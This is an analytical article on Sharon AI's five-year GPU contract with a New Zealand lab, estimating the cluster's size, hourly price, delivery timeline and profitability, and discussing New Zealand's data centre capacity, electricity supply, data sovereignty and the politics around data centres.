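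Whether the contract counts as a lease would not change the cash, but it could change when the income appears in the accounts. Under ASC 606, the standard for ordinary customer contracts, level payments would give revenue of about US$22 million a month. But accountants commonly treat a lease as close to a sale if it covers at least 75% of the asset's remaining life. This contract lasts five years and Sharon AI expects its chips to last six, so it would cover 83%. The company might then have to record its profit on the equipment at the start and much of the remaining income as interest, and account for power and support separately as services.

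Sharon AI's published accounting policy suggests treating the contract as a service rather than a lease. Its 2025 annual report applies ASC 606 to GPU revenue, which the company recognises weekly while the equipment is available to the customer. That suits a take-or-pay contract, in which the customer pays for availability. But Sharon AI wrote the policy for GPUs that it rented out through an online marketplace, which brought in US$1.4 million in 2025. The policy doesn't address a customer that takes a whole cluster for years, and the lease note covers only leases under which Sharon AI pays rent.

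Service treatment is still the best guess because Sharon AI consistently describes the contract as a service. The company and its auditor must judge this from terms that outsiders cannot see. The annual report also disclosed a material weakness (a serious flaw in financial controls) in the company's accounting for complex financial instruments and transactions.

### From prepayment to monthly billing

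In Manning's example contract, the customer makes a prepayment in month 1 and monthly revenue begins in month 5. The company usually targets a prepayment of 10% to 20% of the contract's value. At that rate, the New Zealand lab would prepay between US$132 million and US$264 million.

In May, Manning said the wait for GB300s was 12 to 14 weeks and that networking equipment takes longer, according to MarketBeat. Sharon AI therefore orders network and storage equipment early. By May it had bought enough storage for about 70,000 GPUs. Manning did not say how much storage per GPU that assumed, and a customer wanting three times the usual amount will use it up faster.

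The company also has to pay for the hardware on delivery. Manning said in May that it had funding for the contracts announced by then, which did not include New Zealand. Mitchell reports that the company says it will need debt, equity or asset-backed finance to fund the infrastructure for its customer contracts and the Nvidia agreement.

Manning's outline omits customer acceptance, the step between installation and monthly revenue. In a typical acceptance test, engineers run every GPU at full load for days, measure the speed of the connections between them and check that a long training job can finish. A large new cluster nearly always has some bad cables and faulty chips, which the supplier has to fix before the customer accepts the cluster.

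Sharon AI has not said whether the New Zealand lab's deposit, a prepayment of up to US$264 million, will stay in escrow until acceptance. If it does, Sharon AI could not use the money to help pay for the hardware in 2026 and would have to wait until the hardware was working in 2027.

### When the hardware has to arrive

If July counts as month 1, the New Zealand contract would start earning revenue in November 2026 on the timeline in Manning's example. Sharon AI expects revenue to start two to seven months later than that and gave no reason. The difference would make sense if the hall is not yet ready for liquid-cooled machines, or if the lab doesn't need the computing before 2027. The wait for GPUs does not seem long enough to explain it.

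The company says revenue should commence "across the first and second quarter", which suggests at least two stages. The dates below are counted back from the start of billing, allowing two to four weeks for installation and the 12 to 14 weeks that Manning quoted for GB300s.

| Billing starts | Hardware arrives | Sharon AI orders the GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027, the earliest date | 4 to 18 December 2026 | 28 August to 25 September 2026 |
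| 31 March 2027, the end of the first quarter | 3 to 17 March 2027 | 25 November to 23 December 2026 |
| 30 June 2027, the end of the second quarter | 2 to 16 June 2027 | 24 February to 24 March 2027 |

The dates in the table include no time for acceptance tests. If these took two weeks, every delivery and order would have to come two weeks earlier. To start any billing in the first quarter, Sharon AI therefore needs the first machines in New Zealand by about the beginning of March. Ordering well before the last possible date would be sensible, since GPUs are scarce and networking equipment takes longer to arrive.

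First-year revenue also depends on when in its quarter each stage begins. Assuming two equal stages and level monthly payments, revenue in 2027 would be US$231 million if each stage begins on the first day of its quarter, and about US$165 million if each begins on the last. Both cases would meet Sharon AI's stated schedule.

When an analyst asked on the August call what could delay the company's revenue, Manning named hardware delivery and data centre readiness, both of which depend on other firms. He was talking mainly about the Australian clusters due in 2026, but the New Zealand project faces the same risks. Sharon AI will also have to divide its attention, because it plans to install the 40,000 GPUs of the Nvidia agreement, a much larger project, in the same half-year. Both projects rely on the same installer, World Wide Technology, so trouble in Melbourne could easily delay the work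 in New Zealand.

Manning did not mention the customer's tests as a risk, but by November, according to Sean, customer sign-off was holding up most of Sharon AI's revenue. Sharon AI would go without about US$22 million of revenue for each month the whole New Zealand cluster waited for acceptance, while still paying its landlord and lenders.

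## Chips, power and price: estimates from the published figures

Sharon AI has not published the number of GPUs in the New Zealand contract, the power they need or the price per hour, so the figures for them here are estimates. The published totals suggest about 7,000 to 8,000 GPUs using roughly 14 MW, at US$3.80 to US$4.30 per GPU-hour. At that price the contract should be quite profitable if the lab pays for all five years.

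### Estimating the size from the company's totals

In its June release on the Nvidia agreement, Sharon AI reported 102 MW contracted and expected to have "more than 55,000" GPUs deployed by mid-2027. It raised those figures to 116 MW and "more than 62,000" when it announced the New Zealand deal in July. If the new contract explains the whole change, it accounts for 14 MW and roughly 7,000 GPUs.

1. Power: 116 MW minus 102 MW is 14 MW.
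2. GPUs: 62,000 minus 55,000 is about 7,000.
3. Annual payments: US$1.32 billion over five years is US$264 million a year.
4. Computing supplied: five years have 43,800 hours, so 7,000 GPUs provide about 307 million GPU-hours.
5. Price: US$1.32 billion divided by 307 million is about US$4.30 per GPU-hour.

One contract probably accounts for the whole change. On the August earnings call, SharonAI's chief executive, James Manning, listed the year's signings in order, and the lab's contract was the only one between the Nvidia agreement and early August. The values he listed add up to US$8.84 billion, and he gave the total as roughly US$8.8 billion, so he did not leave out another large contract.

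The GPU count is less certain. The planned totals of "more than 55,000" in June and "more than 62,000" in July are both minimums, so the true increase could be larger or smaller than 7,000. For example, an increase from 55,900 to 62,100 would be only 6,200 GPUs, while one from 55,100 to 62,900 would be 7,800. If the company rounds down to the nearest thousand, the contract could be for anywhere from 6,000 to 8,000 GPUs, with a price from US$5.02 down to US$3.77.

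A later contract with a public GPU count provides a test of the method. On 4 August Sharon AI (2026) announced a five-year, US$373 million agreement with a "global AI platform" in Australia, starting with 2,048 B300s. The company raised its GPU total from 62,000 to 64,000 and its contracted capacity from 116 MW to 120 MW. Subtracting the old GPU total from the new one gives an estimate of 2,000 GPUs, about 2% too low. This result suggests that the company updates its totals contract by contract, but one success does not prove that the method always works.

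The power figure is also about right for 7,000 GPUs.

| Project | Power, MW | GPUs | Kilowatts per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 cluster in the 2025 annual report | 2 | 1,000 | 2.0 |
| Planned expansion at Sydney S6 | about 10 | about 4,608 | 2.2 |
| Nvidia agreement | 72 | up to 40,000 | 1.8 |
| August contract | 4 | 2,048 | 2.0 |
| New Zealand contract (estimate) | 14 | 7,000 | 2.0 |

The Sydney figures come from MarketBeat's account of a talk Manning gave to investors. At the range of power per GPU in the table, 14 MW would support about 6,500 to 7,800 GPUs. The New Zealand cluster's number is probably closer to 6,500, because its extra storage also needs power.

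The overall total also sets a rough upper limit on the number of GPUs for the New Zealand lab. Manning said all 64,000 GPUs were contracted demand. Up to 40,000 belong to the Nvidia agreement, about 8,200 to ESDS and 2,048 to the August customer. That leaves roughly 13,750 for the lab, the unnamed customer with the US$950 million contract and a few small customers such as Canva. The US$950 million customer would need at least 5,200 GPUs unless it pays more per hour than the August customer. The lab could then have about 8,500 at most, or slightly more if the real total is nearer 65,000.

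### Comparison with Sharon AI's other contracts

| Contract | US$ million a year | GPUs | US$ per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESDS, April | 250 | about 8,200 B300s | 3.48 |
| Nvidia's guaranteed minimum, June | 817 | up to 40,000 GB300s | 2.33 |
| New Zealand lab, July (estimate) | 264 | about 7,000, model not disclosed | 4.30 |
| AI platform, August | 75 | 2,048 B300s | 4.16 |

Each price is the annual payment divided by the number of GPUs, then by the 8,760 hours in a year. It covers the hall, power, networking, storage and support as well as the chip. The Nvidia figure is much lower because it is a guarantee against unsold capacity, so it is weak evidence of what customers pay.

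The August release allows for additional deployments during the term. If the US$373 million included them, the price per GPU-hour would be lower than US$4.16. But Manning described the price as "over $4 per GPU hour", which is consistent with the US$373 million covering only the initial 2,048 GPUs.

He also called the August price a record. If he was comparing it with every earlier contract, the New Zealand lab pays at most US$4.16 per GPU-hour, and the US$1.32 billion covers at least 7,250 GPUs. At 7,250 GPUs, the power would be 1.9 kilowatts per GPU, close to the figure for the August contract. The likely range would then narrow from 6,000 to 8,000 GPUs to between 7,250 and 8,000, at US$3.77 to US$4.16 per GPU-hour.

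He may not have meant to include New Zealand. In his prepared remarks, he used "record" to describe a B300 deployment. Answering an analyst later, he said the company had sold both B300 and GB300 capacity at record prices, whether measured per hour or per megawatt. The lab would pay US$18.9 million a year for each megawatt and the August customer US$18.7 million. Because the megawatt figures are rounded to whole numbers, that difference is too small to show which customer pays more.

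### How storage and the chip model affect the price

A 7,000-GPU cluster with 10 petabytes of storage per 1,000 GPUs has 49 petabytes more than it would with the usual 3 per 1,000. The New Zealand lab's payments cover this storage too, so dividing them by GPU-hours overstates what it pays for the GPUs.

The lab's storage price is not public. At 7,000 GPUs, the estimated New Zealand price is about US$0.15 per GPU-hour above the August price, or US$9 million a year. Spread over the extra 49,000 terabytes of storage, that is about US$15 per terabyte a month. If the lab pays more than this for the extra storage, and the August customer has the usual 3 petabytes, the lab pays less than the August customer for the GPUs themselves. The August price could then be a record for GPUs even if the New Zealand contract has only 7,000 of them.

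US$15 per terabyte a month is a modest price for fast storage. Sharon AI's management has described storage as a high-margin business, according to MarketBeat's *SharonAI Holdings, Inc. Class A Common Stock Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*, so the company is unlikely to be selling it at a very low price. At US$50 per terabyte a month, the extra storage would account for US$0.48 of the US$4.30.

The chip model could also affect the price. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks that connect 72 GPUs closely enough for a program to treat them almost as one, which helps with very large models. B300s usually come in servers of eight. Customers would normally pay more for a GB300, so US$4.16 would be a good price for the lab if it is getting GB300s and a more ordinary one for B300s. Manning's remarks about cooling hint that the chips are GB300s, but Sharon AI has not confirmed the model.

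A customer who pays 20% in advance is in effect lending money to the neocloud, and can expect a lower hourly price in return. It is not known whether the New Zealand lab got such a discount.

### Comparison with the market

Sharon AI's prices for B300s rose by about 20% between April and August, from US$3.48 to US$4.16. Part of the increase may reflect the size of the orders, because ESDS took four times as many GPUs and could expect a discount. A July price of between US$3.77 and US$4.16 would fit that trend and be close to the US$4 per hour that Sharon AI assumed when it presented the Sydney S6 plan.

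At SemiAnalysis, Nishball and colleagues put the price of GB300s in mid-2026 at about US$4.00 an hour on a six-year fixed contract, and used US$6.75 as the market price for a one-year rental. Customers pay less per hour for a longer commitment, so a five-year contract should cost somewhat more than US$4.00. The New Zealand estimate is roughly consistent with that.

Axe Compute, another neocloud, has a US$1.5 billion contract for more than 9,200 B300s. It is a useful comparison because it is similar in value and has a stated number of GPUs. Over five years, the price would be no more than US$3.72 per GPU-hour. The New Zealand estimate is 1% to 16% higher, a gap that the additional storage could largely explain. If the Axe Compute contract ran for three years instead, the maximum would be US$6.20 per GPU-hour.

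Figures reported by Sean give some evidence of prices later in the year. By November, Sharon AI's contracted capacity had reached 129 MW and its total contract value US$9.6 billion, up 9 MW and about US$0.8 billion from August. If the additional contracts run for five years and use 2 kilowatts per GPU, they average about US$4.06 per GPU-hour. Rounding in the contract totals alone could move the average by 50 cents in either direction, so the estimate shows only that prices had probably not collapsed. Manning had said in August that he expected strong pricing to continue through the year.

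### A simple profit model

The following model assumes 7,000 GPUs, 14 MW and payments of US$264 million a year. Equipment is the largest cost. At Manning's May figure of US$39 million per megawatt, equipment for 14 MW would cost US$546 million, or US$78,000 per GPU, including networking and ordinary storage.

The hardware cost can be checked against Sharon AI's accounts. Sean reports that at the end of September the company had US$1.39 billion of construction in progress (equipment and other assets it had paid for or received but not yet put into service) and US$89 million of technology equipment. It expected to be billing for 30 MW from January 2027. If all of this spending were for those 30 MW, the cost would be about US$49 million per megawatt. Some of it is probably for later projects, so this is likely a high estimate.

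The extra 49,000 terabytes of storage would add about US$25 million to the cost, or less than 5% of the total, at an assumed price of US$500 per terabyte.

The landlord's fees and the electricity price are not public, so the model uses round numbers.

- **Hall rent:** US$150 per kilowatt a month, or US$25 million a year.
- **Electricity:** US$0.10 per kilowatt-hour, with the full 14 MW in use at all times, or US$12 million a year.
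- **Staff, repairs, software and insurance:** US$15 million a year.
- **Interest:** 9% on a loan of US$410 million, about 75% of the equipment cost, repaid in equal instalments over five years. The interest averages US$23 million a year.

The interest rate is between the 5.9% that CoreWeave paid on a project backed by Meta and the roughly 10% yield on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds.

The remaining cost is depreciation, which spreads the price of equipment over the years a company expects to use it. Sharon AI expects its chips to last about six years. The second column is based on the chips being worth nothing when the five-year contract ends.

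| US$ million a year, average | Equipment lasts six years | Equipment worthless after five |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 264 | 264 |
| Hall rent | −25 | −25 |
| Electricity | −12 | −12 |
| Staff, repairs, software and insurance | −15 | −15 |
| Interest | −23 | −23 |
| Depreciation | −91 | −109 |
| Profit before tax | 98 | 80 |

On these assumptions, Sharon AI would break even at US$2.71 per GPU-hour with a six-year life and US$3.00 with a five-year life. Both are well below the estimated contract price.

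The model somewhat understates Sharon AI's costs because it leaves out the head office and any period in which the company is paying for the hall and the loan but not yet billing the lab. Three months of paying without billing would cost about US$15 million.

At Nvidia's guaranteed price of US$2.33 per GPU-hour, the same hall would lose about US$23 million a year. This roughly matches SemiAnalysis's finding that a neocloud would earn about zero return if Nvidia had to rent all the capacity.

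Companies that rent out chips can report very high margins partly because those margins can exclude depreciation, the biggest cost of the business. MarketBeat describes the projected gross margins for the Sydney S6 plan as high. In the New Zealand model, 80% of revenue is left after rent, electricity and other running costs, but only 46% is left after depreciation is also subtracted.

Sharon AI's cash position looks comfortable once billing starts. The cluster would generate US$212 million a year before loan payments, about twice the US$105 million due, and banks usually want at least 1.3 times. A 10% prepayment would bring in US$132 million. Together with the loan, that would cover US$542 million of the US$546 million equipment bill, so Sharon AI might need very little of its own money, unless the prepayment stays in escrow until the customer accepts the cluster.

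### What the profit depends on most

The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the US$98 million profit with a six-year life.

| Change | Average profit before tax, US$ million a year |
|---|---|
| No change | 98 |
| The lab stops paying after three years and the GPUs then earn US$2.33 per hour | 50 |
| Equipment costs US$49 million per megawatt | 69 |
| Hall rent is twice as high | 73 |
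| Equipment is worth nothing in 2032 | 80 |
| The contract needs 8,000 GPUs, in the same 14 MW | 81 |
| Electricity is twice as expensive | 86 |
| The loan costs 12% | 89 |
| Equipment is worth 40% of its cost in 2032 | 123 |

The profit depends most on the lab paying for the full five years. Even the fairly mild default in the table, in which Sharon AI quickly finds new customers at Nvidia's guaranteed price, would cut the average profit by almost half. If several AI companies ran into trouble at once, many unused GPUs would be on the market and replacement customers might pay much less.

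The cost of equipment has the next largest effect. Sharon AI fixed the contract's value in July but may have ordered much of the hardware later, so it would probably bear any price increase before the order. Doubling the price of electricity matters less, because electricity is only about 5% of revenue in the model. Moving to a place with cheaper power would therefore save Sharon AI a few million dollars a year, which would hardly justify the choice on its own.

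### What the chips may be worth in 2032

If the five years run from the start of billing, the contract will end in the first half of 2032. Depreciated over six years, the equipment would then have a book value of US$91 million, or US$13,000 per GPU. Manning told investors that equipment might have several years of useful life left when a contract ends, depending on the contract's length, but the company's six-year accounting life leaves only one year after a five-year contract.

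The machines' value in 2032 depends on what customers would then pay to rent them. Keeping them running for a sixth year would cost about US$52 million in rent, electricity and other expenses. To cover this, Sharon AI would need US$0.85 per GPU-hour if every GPU were rented for the whole year. On-demand customers come and go, so 70% use might be a more realistic assumption, which raises the minimum to about US$1.21. Below that, Sharon AI would do better to switch the machines off and sell them at whatever price it could get.

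The company would need US$2.33 per GPU-hour, with no idle time, to also recover the remaining US$91 million in a single year. That rate equals Nvidia's average guaranteed price and is 46% below the estimated contract price, but it may still be optimistic for chips first released in 2025. The company could also recover the money by selling the machines for US$13,000 per GPU, or more slowly by renting them out for a seventh or eighth year if they lasted that long.

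New chips are the main threat to that value. On the August call, Manning said Sharon AI had not started pricing Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, but was already seeing extraordinary demand for it and might install it in late 2027 or early 2028. By 2032 the New Zealand machines will compete with Rubin and probably several later generations. A newer GPU usually does more work with the same electricity, so customers will pay less for an hour on an older one.

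The shortage of powered data centre space could make this worse. Every old GPU takes up about 2 kilowatts that a new one could use, which gives a neocloud good reason to remove old machines early. A shortage of GPUs has the opposite effect, because customers who can't get new chips will keep renting old ones. Manning says both space and GPUs are scarce in 2026, but it is hard to know which shortage, if either, will last until 2032.

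Older GPUs can still be useful for running finished models, or inference, which often takes fewer chips working together than training does. Manning expects inference customers to come and go faster than customers with large stores of data. Sharon AI might therefore find customers for the machines in 2032 but have trouble getting another long commitment.

The equipment's resale value at the end of the contract could vary widely. If it is worth 40% of its original cost, Sharon AI will have about US$218 million of assets on top of its profit from the contract. If it is worth nothing, the contract will still have paid for the hardware, because the cluster would generate enough cash to cover the purchase price in about two years and seven months. The resale value therefore affects shareholders' returns more than Sharon AI's ability to repay its lenders.

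## Why New Zealand: buildings, electricity and data kept onshore

Sharon AI said it was entering New Zealand because the country already has data centres and has room for more. In the July statement quoted by Mitchell, Manning called this "a strong foundation for future expansion". He did not mention renewable power, the cool climate or data rules, the country's usual selling points.

Available capacity probably mattered most. In June Sharon AI had only 30 MW left to sell across Australia and New Zealand, so a customer that wanted an estimated 14 MW in the first half of 2027 would have had few sites to choose from. The lab may have had its own reasons for wanting New Zealand, but neither company has given any.

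### Data centres built and planned

Sharon AI will install the chips in partners' existing data centres, according to BCG's *New Zealand* (2026), a report in which the consultancy Boston Consulting Group argues for large-scale data centre development. MBIE's *Data centres* (2026), a July briefing from the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment to the economic growth minister, gives two to four years from the first enquiry as the typical time for a new connection to the national grid. Sharon AI signed in July 2026 and wants to start billing by mid-2027, so it needs a building that already has power or will soon get it.

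Renting also avoids construction costs. BCG estimates that a small data centre costs US$10 million to US$12 million per megawatt, so a new 14 MW building would cost about US$140 million to US$170 million, excluding chips.

Most of the existing data centre capacity is in Auckland. *New Zealand's data centre boom has a lightning blind spot* (Bean, 2026) cites a July market overview that put the city at about 155 MW live, close to 90 MW under construction and more than 300 MW planned. Sharon AI's 14 MW would equal about 9% of the live total. The main projects in the two reports and in company announcements are listed below.

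| Site | Operator | Power, MW | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobsonville and Silverdale, Auckland | CDC | 98 | Operating, with room for another 126 MW |
| Albany, Auckland | Datacom | 10 | Operating |
| Takanini, Auckland | TenPeaks / Spark | 30 | Grid connection due in February 2027 |
| Silverdale, Auckland | CDC | 30 | Grid connection due in February 2027 |
| Henderson, Auckland | Microsoft | 20 | Grid connection due in March 2027 |
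| Makarewa, Southland | Datagrid | 280 | Has consent, but no final decision to build |
| Stratford, Taranaki | CDC and Contact Energy | 250 | Companies plan to seek consent |

No operator appears to have announced a tenant that matches the Sharon AI contract. CDC signed a 555 MW contract with a US customer in May, but that is about 40 times too large. MBIE understood in July that Datagrid had yet to sign its first major customer. Operators often keep tenants' names confidential, so the lack of an announcement does not rule any of them out.

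Fewer data halls are suitable than you would expect from the megawatt totals. A GB300 rack holds 72 GPUs and needs roughly 144 kilowatts, at about 2 kilowatts per GPU. A cluster of 7,000 GPUs would fill about 97 of these racks. Many older halls supply less than a tenth of 144 kilowatts to each rack and cool it with air. GB300 racks are liquid-cooled, so they need pipes that carry coolant to metal plates on the chips, and a heat exchanger that passes the heat to the building's cooling system.

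CDC's two Auckland campuses use closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same water. That makes liquid-cooled racks easier to add, but the pipes may not reach the racks yet. Operators tend to publish a site's total power but not the power available per rack, so outsiders can't tell how many halls in the country could take GB300s today. B300s would give Sharon AI more choice, because they also come in air-cooled servers with eight chips each.

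Skilled workers may be as scarce as data halls. A European expert quoted by BCG said that specialists in commissioning liquid cooling "almost don't exist yet". A shortage of them could delay a cluster even when the building and GPUs are ready.

The room to grow that Manning mentioned is less certain than the existing space. In November the power company Meridian bought 11.27% of Datagrid for US$30 million, according to Mitchell's *Meridian buys stake in Datagrid's Southland AI hub* (2026). Meridian also gave Datagrid an option to buy 140 MW for 15 years, starting between July 2028 and January 2029. A rival, Mercury, had already agreed a similar option, so the two could supply the full 280 MW. Datagrid is aiming for a first phase in 2028. Contact Energy's *Contact, CDC partner to explore data centre development* (2026) describes a "potential data centre" in Taranaki. Sharon AI would therefore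 have to expand mainly in buildings already open or under construction until 2028 at the earliest.

### Electricity and dry years

New Zealand generates about 44 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, mostly from renewable sources. Fossil fuels supplied 19% in 2020, and BCG expects the renewable share to exceed 95% from 2027. More than half of the supply normally comes from hydro dams, whose output depends on rain and melting snow.

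A 14 MW load running all year would use about 0.12 TWh, or 0.3% of national generation. Cooling would add only slightly to this in a modern building. The table compares the load with the national peak of about 6,000 MW, and all its figures are from MBIE except the Sharon AI estimate.

| Load | MW | Share of national peak |
|---|---|---|
| Sharon AI's New Zealand contract (estimate) | 14 | 0.2% |
| All data centres in 2025 | 104 | 1.7% |
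| Datagrid, as consented | 280 | 4.7% |
| Tiwai Point aluminium smelter | about 500 | about 8% |

The Sharon AI cluster would therefore need less than 3% as much power as the smelter, the country's largest industrial user, but its demand would equal about 13% of the data centre industry's 2025 total.

MBIE expects data centre demand to exceed 400 MW by 2035. It also puts the industry's share of electricity use in 2025 at about 0.6%. That is hard to reconcile with the 104 MW figure, because a constant load of that size would be about 2%. The 104 MW may be the most that data centres can draw, with average use far below it, or the two figures may come from sources that count different sites.

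A hydro system is weakest in a dry year, when the lakes run low for weeks or months and other power stations have to make up the difference. Batteries can't fill a gap that long. MBIE says New Zealand is short of firm generation, meaning power stations with stored fuel that can run when needed. Developers had 288 generation projects in the pipeline in 2025, totalling 44,300 MW, but almost all were renewable and many will depend on the weather. Data centres run day and night, and their operators usually want firm supply.

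The government's planned remedies include importing liquefied natural gas. Officials think that if these measures are in place by 2028, data centres that connect afterwards are unlikely to raise prices for other customers. Sharon AI's machines should start earlier, in 2027. However, MBIE expects only 80 MW of new data centre demand during 2026 and 2027, and doesn't expect it to raise prices.

A dry year could still hurt Sharon AI if its electricity price follows the wholesale market. If power rose from US$0.10 to US$0.50 per kilowatt-hour for a month, 14 MW would cost about US$4 million more, compared with about US$22 million in monthly revenue from the lab. A fixed-price contract would leave that risk with the power company. Sharon AI has not said whether its price is fixed or follows the market.

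BCG says large users can buy firm power on long contracts for NZ$100 to NZ$130 per megawatt-hour, and that prices for future delivery fell by 25% to 35% between December 2025 and July 2026. The contract prices equal about 6 to 8 US cents per kilowatt-hour at the exchange rate implied by press reports of the deal. The profit model above assumes 10 cents, so Sharon AI would save US$3 million to US$5 million a year before network charges and any margin for the landlord. That is too little to have decided the choice of New Zealand.

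### Cables and delay

Data reaches New Zealand through undersea fibre-optic cables. BCG counts four in service, running to Australia and the United States, and four more in development. Datagrid has also proposed one to Australia, according to MBIE's *Meeting with representatives from Datagrid New Zealand Limited* (2025). A modern cable can carry tens of terabits per second, although a customer normally rents only a small part of that capacity.

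Distance adds a delay that extra cable capacity can't remove. Light travels about 200 kilometres through fibre in a millisecond. Sydney is about 2,150 kilometres from Auckland in a straight line, so a signal needs at least about 22 milliseconds to get there and back. For Los Angeles, about 10,500 kilometres away, the minimum is about 105 milliseconds. Real delays are longer because cables don't run straight and equipment along the way adds delay.

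This matters little for training. The constant traffic between GPUs stays inside one hall, where a signal crosses 100 metres in half a microsecond. The lab only has to send the training data in from abroad and copy the finished model out. Copying many petabytes can take weeks, but the lab could start training before the transfer finished. A two-terabyte model would take under three minutes to send over a 100-gigabit connection.

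Serving users is more sensitive to delay than training, because each request has to travel to the data centre and back. MBIE rates sensitivity to delay as low for AI training and high for real-time use, and considers New Zealand less competitive for global services because of its distance. BCG expects the country to win some of this work as well. New Zealand's competitiveness probably depends on the product. Someone in California waiting several seconds for a written answer would hardly notice another tenth of a second. But an AI agent running in New Zealand that made 200 requests in a row to a service in Los Angeles would lose at least 21 seconds to distance, and even short delays are annoying in a spoken conversation. Australian users are close enough for most purposes.

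If a cable failed, a training job could continue on data already on site, but customers overseas would lose access to a model served from New Zealand unless another cable could carry the traffic.

### What "sovereign" computing protects

Sharon AI often calls its infrastructure sovereign. *Sharon AI signs 600-petabyte sovereign AI deal with VAST* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company applies the term to a cloud serving governments, businesses, researchers and AI companies across the region. The word can refer to data residency, which means that the data stays in a particular country, or to data sovereignty, the stronger claim that the country's own laws and institutions decide who can use the data.

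Manning, SharonAI's chief executive, argues that data rules are driving demand. On the August earnings call, he told investors that data residency and sovereignty requirements were becoming more important in a number of markets, and that the first New Zealand facility extended the company's "locally hosted model". He said this mattered most to regulated customers and those with sensitive data.

There is a market for local hosting. In November CDC became the first data centre provider approved for New Zealand's expanded government marketplace, so government agencies can now buy its hosting and networking services more directly, according to *CDC Data Centres NZ wins first govt marketplace approval* (MacAndrew, 2026). The approval is only indirect evidence of demand for Sharon AI's services, because an agency that puts its own machines in a CDC hall keeps more control than one that rents machines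 from a neocloud such as Sharon AI.

Manning's argument is weaker for the lab's contract. A global lab can train on data from anywhere, and few rules would require it to keep that data in New Zealand. An Australian bank that must process its records in Australia could not use a cluster in Auckland for that work. The lab may want to serve New Zealand agencies and companies from inside the country, but those customers alone would probably not need 7,000 GPUs.

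Hosting in New Zealand helps with some risks and not with others.

| Risk | Does hosting in New Zealand help? |
|---|---|
| A customer breaks a rule that its data must stay in the country | Yes, if the backups stay there too |
| Undersea cables fail | Yes, for users in New Zealand |
| A US court orders Sharon AI to hand over data | Not much, unless only the customer can decrypt it |
| A foreign court orders the lab to hand over its own data | No, if the lab falls under that court's authority |
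| Sharon AI runs out of money | No |

The word "sovereign" is hardest to justify when a US court orders a company to hand over data. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, can require a provider under US jurisdiction to produce data it possesses or controls, even if it stores that data abroad. Sharon AI's Nasdaq listing alone might not settle whether the law applies to it, but the company is also incorporated in Delaware and has a US business. US export rules on advanced chips can also apply after the hardware leaves the country.

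Encryption reduces the exposure, because Sharon AI can hand over only encrypted files if the lab holds the only keys. But GPUs normally have to work on readable data, so the operator may still be able to read it unless the lab uses hardware that protects data during processing. Encryption also doesn't help against an order to the lab itself, which has the keys.

Local hosting gives New Zealand's courts and regulators authority over the building and the equipment inside it. The EU also recognises the country's data protection as adequate, so European companies can send personal data there without the legal safeguards they need for many other countries. This recognition could be more useful to a global lab than a promise that its data will never leave New Zealand.

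*Sovereignty by design* (Mills, 2026) argues that a mix of local and global systems could protect New Zealand's services from cyberattacks and natural hazards without giving up control of critical data. Mills works for Microsoft, which sells such a mix, but the point about hazards is sound. Keeping every copy in a small, earthquake-prone country would satisfy a strict residency rule but leave the data less safe.

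Some governments also use "sovereign" to mean that a country's own researchers and companies have access to computing. If the lab reserves the entire cluster for five years, none will be left for them. Australia now expects data centre developers to support local research and innovation, for example by giving startups and researchers access on favourable terms. MBIE told ministers that New Zealand could follow this model.

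### Power, water and local benefit

Public opposition has focused on projects much larger than Sharon AI's, especially Datagrid's 78,000-square-metre site at Makarewa, near Invercargill. On 26 July, ten days after Sharon AI announced its contract, the Green Party called for a one-year pause on consents for new AI data centres. *Call for one-year pause on consenting new AI data centres* (Swarbrick, 2026) objected that developers could get consent without community input, and said that data centres overseas had raised power prices and damaged water supplies.

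The power companies reply to concerns about prices by saying that a large customer lets them build more generation. Mercury told the Otago Daily Times (*AI factory means more turbines*) that its sale to Datagrid would lead to more renewable development and eventually help with prices. This works only if the new power stations open by the time the data centre does. In Ireland, data centres' share of national electricity use rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024, and the strain led to an effective freeze on new connections from 2021. MBIE expects data centres to use only about 2% of New Zealand's electricity by 2030.

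BCG says households should not face any net increase in grid costs. MBIE agrees that a new customer can lower everyone's charges by sharing the fixed costs, but says that if the customer requires a major upgrade, other users who benefit from it may have to pay part of the bill. MBIE's account is more convincing because it explains when each outcome would occur. A single 14 MW tenant in an existing building is unlikely to require such an upgrade, though MBIE sees possible limits emerging on Auckland's local network.

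Datagrid's consent may allow it to use far more water than the company says it will. BCG says the consent allows Datagrid to draw 200,000 cubic metres, which it compares to less than three golf courses. It also reports Datagrid's claim that the site will use less than a 1,000-cow dairy farm, which can use up to 20,000 cubic metres a year. If the consent limit is also annual, it is ten times the farm's maximum. Datagrid may well stay below 20,000 cubic metres, since it plans to cool mostly with air and collect rainwater, but the consent would not require it to.

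CDC's closed-loop cooling systems save an estimated 706 million litres of water a year across its two Auckland campuses, compared with evaporative cooling. Sharon AI has not said how its own hall is cooled.

The Sharon AI contract will probably bring New Zealand a modest benefit. BCG expects a large AI data centre to create about one permanent job, direct or indirect, per megawatt, which would be about 14 jobs here. It also assumes that all computing equipment is imported. In the profit model above, which uses round numbers, hall rent and electricity come to US$37 million a year, or 14% of what the lab pays. They are the main part of that payment likely to be spent in New Zealand, so the NZ$2.26 billion in local headlines is a poor measure of the gain to the local economy.

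BCG responds to this kind of objection with a larger plan for 1,000 MW of new data centres and the power stations and cables to support them. It estimates that the plan would bring NZ$25 billion to NZ$35 billion of private investment and up to 3,500 construction jobs at the peak. Most of those jobs would come from new construction, so a tenant moving into an existing hall would not create them.

### Government policy and the 2026 election

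The government wants this investment. On 1 July its investment agency, Invest New Zealand, published a prospectus promising the fastest route to large-scale, clean AI computing in the Asia-Pacific region. In the briefing dated 2 July, MBIE officials advised that the case for substantial intervention was weak because the existing market rules could probably handle the expected growth. They favoured telling developers early what the government would expect.

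Prime Minister Christopher Luxon called the Greens' position "alarmist" but moved towards tighter rules within a day. According to 1News' *Govt wants 'common-sense' rules around big data centres* (2026), Luxon wanted a "compact" with the industry requiring large data centres to provide additional electricity generation. He still opposed a pause because of how investors would interpret it.

In August his National Party promised to require new data centres to be accompanied by new, firmed generation, meaning generation with backup for when the wind or sun fails. Swarbrick (2026), in *Nat’s rushed data centre policy fails people and planet*, objected that the promise did not require the generation to be renewable, so developers could use gas or coal. She also pointed to the 84 diesel generators planned for Datagrid's site. Her first criticism is stronger, because the diesel generators are for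 emergencies and would normally run very little.

Labour, the main opposition party, did not back the pause. In September it proposed new oversight of AI and new copyright rules (Mitchell, 2026, *Labour unveils AI plan with tougher rules in New Zealand*).

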